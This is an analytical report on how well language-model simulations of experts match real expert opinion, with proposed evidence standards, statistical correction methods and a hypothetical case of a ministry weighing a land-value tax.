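Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, obtained much closer averages. They used a survey in which 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science had rated 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist", from 0 to 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered as each of the 535 people. The prompt for a physicist gave their field, their years of research, and whether their work was mainly theoretical or experimental, and basic or applied. The prompt for a philosopher gave their stated position on scientific realism, roughly the view that successful science describes the world as it really is.

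Across the statements, the simulated averages differed from the real ones by a mean of 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. The model was released before the survey was published, so it probably hadn't memorised the results. Two other models, GPT-4 and GPT-5 nano, did about as well on the physicists, with differences of 8.6 and 8.5 points.

We can learn very little about individuals from these figures. If physicists' ratings of a statement are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a simulation that answers 50 for everyone gets the average exactly right but is wrong by 25 points for the typical physicist. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera found many roughly flat distributions among the real people, and even more that peaked at one end of the scale, whereas the simulated ratings nearly always formed a bell curve.

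The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, was on average 14.7 points larger for real physicists than for simulated ones, and 12.2 points larger for real philosophers. Answers spread evenly from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of about 29. If real experts' answers were spread that way, a simulated group with a standard deviation 14.7 points lower would have a variance ratio of 0.24.

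A human judge who saw the two sets of ratings as charts would have little trouble telling the two populations apart. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera argue that a judge would probably fail, because the ranges of one standard deviation around the averages overlap. But such ranges overlap easily when real opinions vary so much, and even a group that always answered 50 would often fall within the real experts' range.

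They acknowledge that similarity at the individual level "can be limited". They also suggest that the model used more than each philosopher's stated position, because simulated philosophers with the same position gave different answers. But the philosopher's prompt they print contains nothing else about the person, so random variation between runs could explain those differences. Running each prompt several times would show whether it does.

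The simulated people were also more consistent in their philosophy than the real ones, by 7.7 points for physicists and 5.0 for philosophers on a scale from 0 to 50. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera remark, as a provocation, that this might make machines the better philosophers. But the extra consistency makes the simulation less accurate, and it fits the excessive correlations that Bang and colleagues found in the simulated public. The model correctly showed physicists leaning more towards realism than philosophers, but the simulated gap was 2.3 points, about half the real gap of 4.3.

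### Simulated deliberation

Experts who disagree often talk until they reach a joint answer, and a simulation might reproduce that too. A study by He and colleagues used records from two education experts who had separately labelled 825 remarks by tutors, for example as giving a hint or praising effort. The experts disagreed on 336 remarks and later agreed on a label for each. The researchers gave two copies of GPT-4o the experts' original labels for these remarks and let the copies debate for up to ten rounds.

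The simulated debates reached the experts' agreed label in 52.1% of cases, and in 47.6% when each copy also had a persona drawn from the expert's doctoral thesis. Each debate started with two candidate labels, so if the experts always settled on one of those two, a coin toss would have been right half the time. Any cases where the experts chose a third label would lower that baseline, but He and colleagues don't report how often this happened. They counted simulated debates that ended without agreement as wrong. If those debates are left out, the success rates were about 59% without personas and 53% with them.

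The researchers also had GPT-4o label all 825 remarks under each persona, without seeing the experts' labels. The two simulated experts disagreed on 13% of the remarks (110), whereas the real ones had disagreed on 41%. Debate again helped little, as the final labels matched the experts' consensus 41.3% of the time, the same as the better of the two simulated experts alone. The researchers scored these labels only against the consensus, but they had each expert's original labels and could also have checked whether each persona was closer to its own expert than to the other.

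### Richer sources and several base models

The doctoral theses may have failed because a thesis shows what a scholar has studied, but perhaps not how she would classify a tutor's remark. Earlier survey answers may be more useful, since adding them improved the simulations in the interview study.

Kumagae and Kaneko found that the gap was smaller for some models when the prompt included all of a simulated respondent's earlier answers instead of up to three. Stronger models and more reasoning also sometimes helped. But no version did as well as a simple statistical model that was fitted to the real answers and reproduced the correlations between pairs of questions. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a small share of the real answers made simulated people more varied and their distribution more realistic. These studies all simulated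 the general public, so the size of any benefit for experts is unknown.

Bang and colleagues added stable differences without using anyone's individual answers. For instance, they told a simulated person that her views on taxes were more conservative than those of most people who shared her politics. When the simulated people were about as consistent as real people, this method gave the most realistic correlations in all six comparisons. The differences were assigned at random, which is acceptable for an imaginary public. An analyst who did the same for named economists might get the right amount of disagreement but attribute the wrong views to each person, so she has to base the differences on what each economist has said.

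Adding base models increases the spread of answers but doesn't make any persona more accurate. He and colleagues had four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, label the 825 remarks with each expert's persona and without a persona. Agreement (κ) between different personas on the same model ranged from 0.68 to 0.90, but agreement between different models with the same persona was only 0.48 to 0.64. The simulated cybersecurity panels in the Delphi reruns also differed more by model than by persona. An analyst who pooled answers from several models could raise the variance ratio to 1 without capturing any more of the experts' real disagreement.

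Disagreement between models can still help in choosing which questions to put to real people. He and colleagues had six models label 6,595 new remarks, then asked the two experts to label some of the remarks the models disagreed on and explain their labels. A model used the explanations to rewrite the labelling instructions. With the new instructions, the models matched 64.9% of the experts' agreed labels, compared with 57.8% with the instructions the experts had developed over six months. The researchers didn't test explanations of randomly chosen remarks, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from choosing disputed ones.

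## Deciding which policy uses the evidence supports

Using simulated disagreement to choose questions for real experts carries little risk. But a minister who reads in a simulation's results that most economists oppose a tax will probably act on that without checking. The evidence a simulation needs therefore depends on what people will do with its answers and whether anyone would notice a mistake. Similarly, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* argues that a rough estimate of risk may be enough to rank safety measures, but not to decide whether a danger has crossed a legal limit.

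The table lists five uses, from least to most demanding. No source sets pass marks for them, so the results in the third column are proposals, based on how much harm a wrong answer would do and how easily someone would catch it.

| Use | Tests needed | Result that would suffice (proposed) | What should still go to real experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding arguments and testing draft questions | For arguments, a check of each one on its merits; for questions, a comparison with real answers to at least 20 new ones | For questions, a rank correlation of at least 0.5, and higher than a simple baseline's | The final questionnaire |
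| Anticipating a named expert's objections | A post-cutoff test on her own statements, and a blind judgment by people who know her work | A list of ten includes at least two-thirds of the objections she raises, and more than a list taken from her old statements | How strongly she objects, and what would change her mind |
| Reporting how expert opinion divides | New questions put to a real panel, including checks on spread | The simulated panel is as close to the real one as a second real panel would be | The question itself, put to a random sample |
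| Supplying a number to a risk model | At least 50 known quantities from the same field, and a comparison with experts' first-round Delphi answers | The 80% ranges contain 70% to 90% of the true values, and the error is smaller than the best baseline's | Any number that could change the decision |
| Attributing a view to a real person | No test is enough | Her own statement or written confirmation | Every attribution |

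### Why the requirements rise

An argument can be useful no matter who thought of it. If a simulated Acemoglu objects that billionaires will move their money into assets that are hard to value, the analyst can look into valuation without knowing whether the real Acemoglu would agree. *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) recommends using policy simulations this way, to help people discover questions they hadn't thought to ask. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) likewise recommends using them to support decision-makers in early planning, but never to replace them. The main risk is that a long list of arguments looks complete when it isn't. Hullman and colleagues cite Messeri and Crockett's warning about this "illusion of exploratory breadth".

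Fidelity matters more when the analyst uses simulated answers to choose between draft questions. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, tested this on the Baltimore Area Survey, an annual survey of residents. Using the personal details and earlier answers of the 1,271 people who took part in 2025, they had GPT-4.1 simulate each person's answers to 22 questions that were new for 2026. They registered the predictions in July 2026, before the survey began, so the model couldn't have seen the results.

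The simulation ranked the questions by their average answer fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.71, compared with about 0.2 for two statistical baselines. It was much worse at predicting which questions would produce the most varied answers (0.31) and which would divide conservatives from liberals (0.08). The choice of questions may partly explain the 0.08. Many concerned everyday matters such as local shops and open windows, and even two random halves of the real respondents had a correlation of only 0.35 on that ranking. But the halves had a correlation of 0.92 on how varied the answers were, so inconsistency in the human data doesn't explain the 0.31. An analyst could use a simulation like this to spot a question that nearly everyone will agree with, but not to find the questions that will divide people most.

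Bafna and colleagues set their standards in advance as significance levels. With 22 questions, a correlation of about 0.36 was enough to pass the test on average answers. The proposed threshold of 0.5 is stricter because many questions can be in the wrong order even when the correlation is unlikely to be due to chance.

When a minister has to face a critic at a hearing, her staff can use a simulation of the critic to list likely objections. Preparing for an unnecessary objection takes the staff an hour, while a missing one may embarrass her in public. The test should therefore count how many of the critic's actual objections were on the list. The list needs a fixed length, since a list of 100 would include nearly everything and be no use to the staff. They also shouldn't rehearse only with the simulation, because the simulated justices in the moot-court study rarely objected even when the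 lawyer provoked them.

Using a simulated panel to report how experts divide is more demanding because the simulated answers become the evidence. A panel that passes the proposed test is good enough for planning, such as estimating how many real experts a survey will need, but the percentages given to the minister should still come from real experts who answered the actual question. Simulated answers can at most make those percentages more precise.

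An analyst choosing a number for a risk model may want either the experts' estimate or the best estimate. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for using models' own numbers. Vivalt gave models the registered plans of economic studies, mostly randomised trials, and asked them to forecast the results, which came out after the models' cutoffs. Across 862 forecasts from 21 papers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect found in the other papers. The models' 80% ranges also contained roughly 80% of the results, whereas the ranges from the simulated cybersecurity panels were mostly too narrow.

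The average error was 0.098, nearly twice the median, so some forecasts missed badly. The 862 forecasts also provide much less evidence than 862 separate studies would. More importantly, Vivalt asked the models for their own forecasts and scored them against the results, so the study measures accuracy rather than fidelity. An analyst could cite the study as a reason to ask a model directly for a number, but she couldn't then describe that number as expert judgment.

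Before spending money on better estimates, the analyst should run the risk model with the lowest and highest plausible values. If the same policy comes out best whether 5% or 15% of billionaires leave California, a rough estimate is enough. If the best policy changes at 8%, she should ask real experts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* warns that when the risk model is about AI, the estimates may come from the same kind of system that is being assessed. It adds that policymakers may distrust a simulated expert's estimate, even an accurate one, because models lack the institutional standing of human experts.

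No test score justifies telling a legislator that Acemoglu supports a tax when he hasn't said so. If each simulated economist matched the real one's position 90% of the time, that would be an excellent result. But assuming independent errors, a brief that named 20 economists would have only a 12% chance of stating every position correctly. Those it misrepresented would have good reason to complain, since the analyst could have asked them.

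### Does success on tested questions carry over to new ones?

An analyst might test a simulated panel on 20 tax questions and then rely on it for the next one. Hullman and colleagues call this approach "validate-then-simulate", a name they take from Kozlowski and Evans. They argue that it can't guarantee valid conclusions about new questions, even if the simulation did very well on the old ones.

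Their argument depends on two conditions from Ludwig and colleagues. The first is the no-leakage condition, which fails if the model's training data included the tested questions but not the new ones. The second is that the model's errors must not distort the quantity the analyst wants to estimate. Suppose a simulated panel overstates support for a tax by five points among economists and understates it by five points among lawyers. If the panel has equal numbers of each, its overall percentage is right, but the gap between the professions is off by ten points. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and co-authors in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but an estimate based on those labels was off by about 30%, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

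The analyst can look for such patterns on the questions she has tested. She can't rule them out on the new question without the real answers, which would make the simulation unnecessary.

People's skills also tend to carry over to similar tasks more predictably than a model's do. Ludwig and colleagues cite a model that could reliably calculate (9/5)x + 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but not (7/5)x + 31. The first formula had presumably appeared many times in the model's training data. A person who could do the first calculation could do the second. Current models may well manage both, but a model could still be reliable about a familiar tax and unreliable about an unfamiliar one.

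Still, validate-then-simulate gives the analyst a kind of guarantee if she defines a pool of questions and draws from it at random. Suppose the simulated percentages were never more than ten points off on 20 questions. If she draws a 21st from the same pool, each of the 21 is equally likely to have the largest error, so the chance that the new one is the worst is about 1 in 21. Hullman and colleagues accept this kind of reasoning when they endorse Manning and Horton's method of sampling from a defined set of scenarios. A ten-point error also may not matter, since it wouldn't change the majority on a panel that splits 80 to 20.

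The Baltimore study gives some evidence that results carry over. In a pilot on the 2024 survey, the simulation predicted every group difference except the one between conservatives and liberals, and the same was true in 2026. The pilot therefore showed where the later test would succeed and fail, although both used the same survey in the same area.

An official with a deadline tomorrow can't survey anybody, so the alternative to a simulation is often the analyst's own guess. A tested simulation may well be better than that, but many researchers don't attempt such tests. A review by Larooij and Törnberg, cited in *GPS-Bench* (2026), found that 15 of 35 studies of simulated societies relied on plausibility alone.

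The disagreement is about whether the new question belongs to the tested pool. A slightly different wealth tax in another state probably does, but a tax on data centres probably doesn't. Policymakers usually want advice on proposals that differ from earlier ones, and nobody draws those at random. Validate-then-simulate is therefore reasonable for the first two uses, where mistakes do little harm, and for estimating quantities that closely resemble the known ones. It isn't enough for telling a minister how experts divide on a proposal unlike those tested.

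Researchers can also simulate first, then put only the most promising questions or designs to real people. Hullman and colleagues consider this less risky, but a simulation can still lead researchers to test the wrong ones. Models tend to exaggerate effects, and they are least reliable on small ones. In four simulated experiments by Manning and co-authors, the model got the direction of 10 out of 12 effects right, and both mistakes were among the smaller effects.

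### Correcting a simulated panel with real answers

Suppose an association of tax scholars has 440 members. An analyst simulates all of them, then puts the question to 40 members whom she has drawn at random. Statistical correction uses those 40 pairs of real and simulated answers to estimate the simulation's average error, and removes it from the other 400 simulated answers. The method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) does this by adding the average real-minus-simulated error to the simulated mean:

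corrected mean = (1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)

Here fⱼ are the simulated answers of the N members she didn't ask, and yᵢ and fᵢ are the real and simulated answers of the n members she did. If the 400 simulated answers average 3.4, and the 40 members she asked average 3.5 in simulation but 2.9 in reality, the corrected mean is 3.4 + (2.9 − 3.5) = 2.8.

Over many random draws of 40 members, this estimate is right on average, however bad the simulation is. A bad simulation makes it less precise, though. Precision depends on the variance of the estimate, where smaller is better:

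variance = σy²/n + σf² × (1/n + 1/N) − 2ρσyσf/n

σy² and σf² are the variances of the real and simulated answers, and ρ is the correlation between them. If both variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.6, the result is 0.025 + 0.0275 − 0.03 = 0.0225. The 40 real answers alone would give 0.025, so the 400 simulated scholars have added about as much information as four real ones. If the correlation is only 0.3, the variance rises to 0.0375, and the analyst would have done better to ignore the simulation. With these numbers, she needs a correlation above 0.55 just to break even.

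She can avoid most of this loss by giving the simulated answers less weight:

corrected mean = (1/n) Σ yᵢ + λ × [(1/N) Σ fⱼ − (1/n) Σ fᵢ]

Setting λ to 1 gives the first formula, and setting it to 0 uses only the real answers. The variance is lowest when λ = ρσy / [σf × (1 + n/N)], which makes λ 0.55 for a correlation of 0.6 and 0.27 for a correlation of 0.3.

| Correlation | Variance at full weight | Same precision as | Variance at best weight | Same precision as |
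|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.0225 | 44 real scholars | 0.0168 | 59 real scholars |
| 0.3 | 0.0375 | 27 real scholars | 0.0230 | 44 real scholars |

Adding more simulated scholars would hardly help. With a correlation of 0.6 and the best weight, even an unlimited number would reduce the variance only to 0.016, equivalent to about 63 real scholars.

The analyst doesn't know the best weight, however, and has to estimate it from the same 40 people. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calculates that when the answers follow a bell curve and simulated answers are unlimited, the weighted estimate beats the real answers alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), or 0.16 for 40 people. Using the same answers to choose the weight and estimate the mean also tends to make the margin of error too small. To avoid this, the analyst can choose the weight on one half of the 40 and apply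 it to the other half, then swap the halves and average the results. The correlation then has to exceed 0.24, so a simulation with a correlation of 0.3 would barely be worth including.

A simulated panel that badly understates how much scholars disagree can still help to estimate their average, so low spread matters less here than elsewhere. If the simulated answers varied only half as much as the real ones, giving them full weight would work almost as well as giving them the best weight, and the variance at a correlation of 0.6 would be 0.0169.

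In practice, adding simulated answers to human ones has improved precision only slightly. In a study Hullman and colleagues describe, adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones improved precision by no more than another 1,275 human decisions would have. Another project, with 100 human answers, gained at most 14%. In the example of the 440 scholars, a correlation of about 0.35 and the best weight would give a similar gain. Hullman and colleagues also note that once a researcher has enough real answers to estimate the error reliably, she may be just as happy using those answers alone.

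The correction also fails if the 40 aren't a random sample. If mainly supporters of the tax reply, the correction will push the estimate towards support. More elaborate methods can adjust for differences between those who reply and everyone else, but only if the analyst correctly models either who replies or how they answer.

None of this corrects one expert's answer to one new question. The correction removes the average error that the simulated scholars share but leaves each scholar's own error in place. With a correlation of 0.6, the differences between real and simulated answers have a variance of 1 + 1 − 1.2 = 0.8. After the correction, the standard error for an individual is about 0.9 points, compared with about 1 point if every scholar were given the panel's average answer.

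If Acemoglu hasn't answered the question, the analyst can't observe the simulation's error for him or infer it from the errors for 40 other people. Averaging the simulation's errors on questions he has answered would only help her estimate his average answer across similar questions. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) likewise excludes the simulation of individual behaviour, and proposes using model estimates of averages only after they pass tests of calibration, feasibility and equivalence.

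### How many real answers a simulation is worth

Gao and colleagues call the amount of real data that a model's predictions are worth its equivalent sample size:

N* = the smallest N for which e(N) ≤ e(model)

e(model) is the language model's prediction error, and e(N) is the average error of an ordinary statistical method trained on N real cases. The test compared GPT-4 with two standard methods at predicting four facts about people in a US household survey released after the model's cutoff.

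| Fact predicted | Equivalent sample size, lower limit |
|---|---|
| Home ownership | 590 to 676 |
| Drinking | 41 to 59 |
| Hourly wage | 17 to 20 |
| Smoking | 1 |

Each range covers the two comparison methods. The figures are the lower limits of 95% intervals with no upper limit, so the true values could be higher. Gao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was essentially no help in predicting smoking, but a lower limit of 1 is not enough on its own to show that.

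GPT-4's error rates were similar for home ownership (24%) and smoking (23%), but its predictions were worth hundreds of real cases for home ownership and possibly none for smoking. This is probably because most people don't smoke, so always predicting "no" already does well.

An analyst could apply the measure to tax scholars by training a simple method to predict their answers from their profession and field, then finding how many real answers it needs to match the simulation's accuracy on the rest. But few expert surveys are large enough for a precise comparison, and the result would apply only to that question, model, prompt and comparison method. It also wouldn't be comparable with the 59 scholars in the correction example, which concerns a panel's average rather than predictions about individuals.

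### A ministry's decision

In a hypothetical case, a finance minister is considering an annual tax on land values. She asks to have, within eight weeks, a page on what experts think of it, and suggests using a language model.

The official in charge first asks what the page is for. The minister wants to know the main objections to the tax, the share of the country's public-finance academics who support it, the share of landowners who will appeal against their valuations, and the views of three well-known professors. One test can't cover all four, so the official writes a separate plan for each.

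She downloads a model released before the ministry announced the proposal, turns off web search and simulates all 455 academics on a professional association's list. Under her plan, she can use the simulated percentages only to correct real ones, and only if they reduce the margin of error by at least a fifth. A university statistician keeps the predictions and scores them. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) recommend this kind of separation in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* because an organisation that commissions a simulation may have an interest in the result.

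The official then sends a short private questionnaire to 55 academics drawn at random, and 40 reply. Their comments contain nine distinct objections. The simulation's list of ten included seven of the nine, while a list taken from the academics' old papers included five. Both lists missed an objection from respondents who had worked with the land register, that it is badly out of date in rural districts. The simulation has passed its test, but the page uses the real comments, including the one about the register.

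The simulated percentages do much worse. Among the 400 academics who didn't get the questionnaire, 60% of the simulations support the tax. Of the 40 who replied, only 14 support it, but 25 of their simulations do. Without the questionnaire, the minister might have told parliament that most academics supported the tax.

Correcting the simulated figure at full weight gives 60 + (35 − 62.5) = 32.5%, with a margin of error of about 18 points. The real answers alone give 35%, plus or minus 15 points. Even the best weight would reduce the margin only to 14 points, far short of the required one-fifth reduction. The official therefore drops the simulated answers and uses the remaining weeks to invite more academics. Another 40 replies would reduce the margin to about 10 points. She also reports how many people didn't reply, since the margin doesn't account for the fact that they might hold different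 views.

For the appeals, she finds only eight comparable figures published since the model's release, too few for the test she had planned. The simulated experts' estimates range from 4% to 15% of owners, and the tribunals can handle 8%. Since different figures within that range could lead to different decisions, she runs a short Delphi study with valuation officers and tribunal judges.

In the simulation, one of the three professors opposed the tax. When the official phones her, she says she would support it if farms were exempt, and she approves a two-sentence quotation. The second professor recently published an article on the subject, which the official cites. The third doesn't want to comment, so the page doesn't mention him.

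The Delphi panel expects about 11% of owners to appeal, more than the tribunals can handle. The minister decides to go ahead with a public consultation but delay the tax until the ministry has updated the register and hired more tribunal staff.

The official files a record of who commissioned the simulation, who tested it, what it got wrong and how the academics can challenge it. Luo and colleagues ask for such records and want developers to keep them up to date. They warn that a flawed result can become an accepted baseline once it enters the policy record. The official therefore lists the 60% figure as wrong in the test report and leaves it out of the minister's page.

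If a colleague later wants to use the simulation for an inheritance tax, with a newer model and a shorter prompt, each change calls for a new test. Ludwig and colleagues found that the choice of model and wording could change the size and even the direction of an estimate. In the Baltimore study, fine-tuning the model on the 2025 survey gave a correlation of 0.11 for the difference between conservatives and liberals, while fine-tuning on the 2024 survey gave 0.54. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) concludes that researchers should check simulated answers against human answers for each hypothesis and model.

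To test the new model and prompt, the colleague can rerun the land-tax questions and compare the results with the 40 real answers, which the ministry has kept on its own computers. If she uses those answers to choose a prompt, she'll need new ones for the test. She should also repeat the test after any event that could have changed the academics' minds, such as an influential new study.

The land-tax answers can't show how well the simulation works for an inheritance tax, so she needs to survey a new random sample of academics about that tax. Until they reply, she can use the simulation to collect arguments and draft her questionnaire, but not to tell the minister what the academics think.
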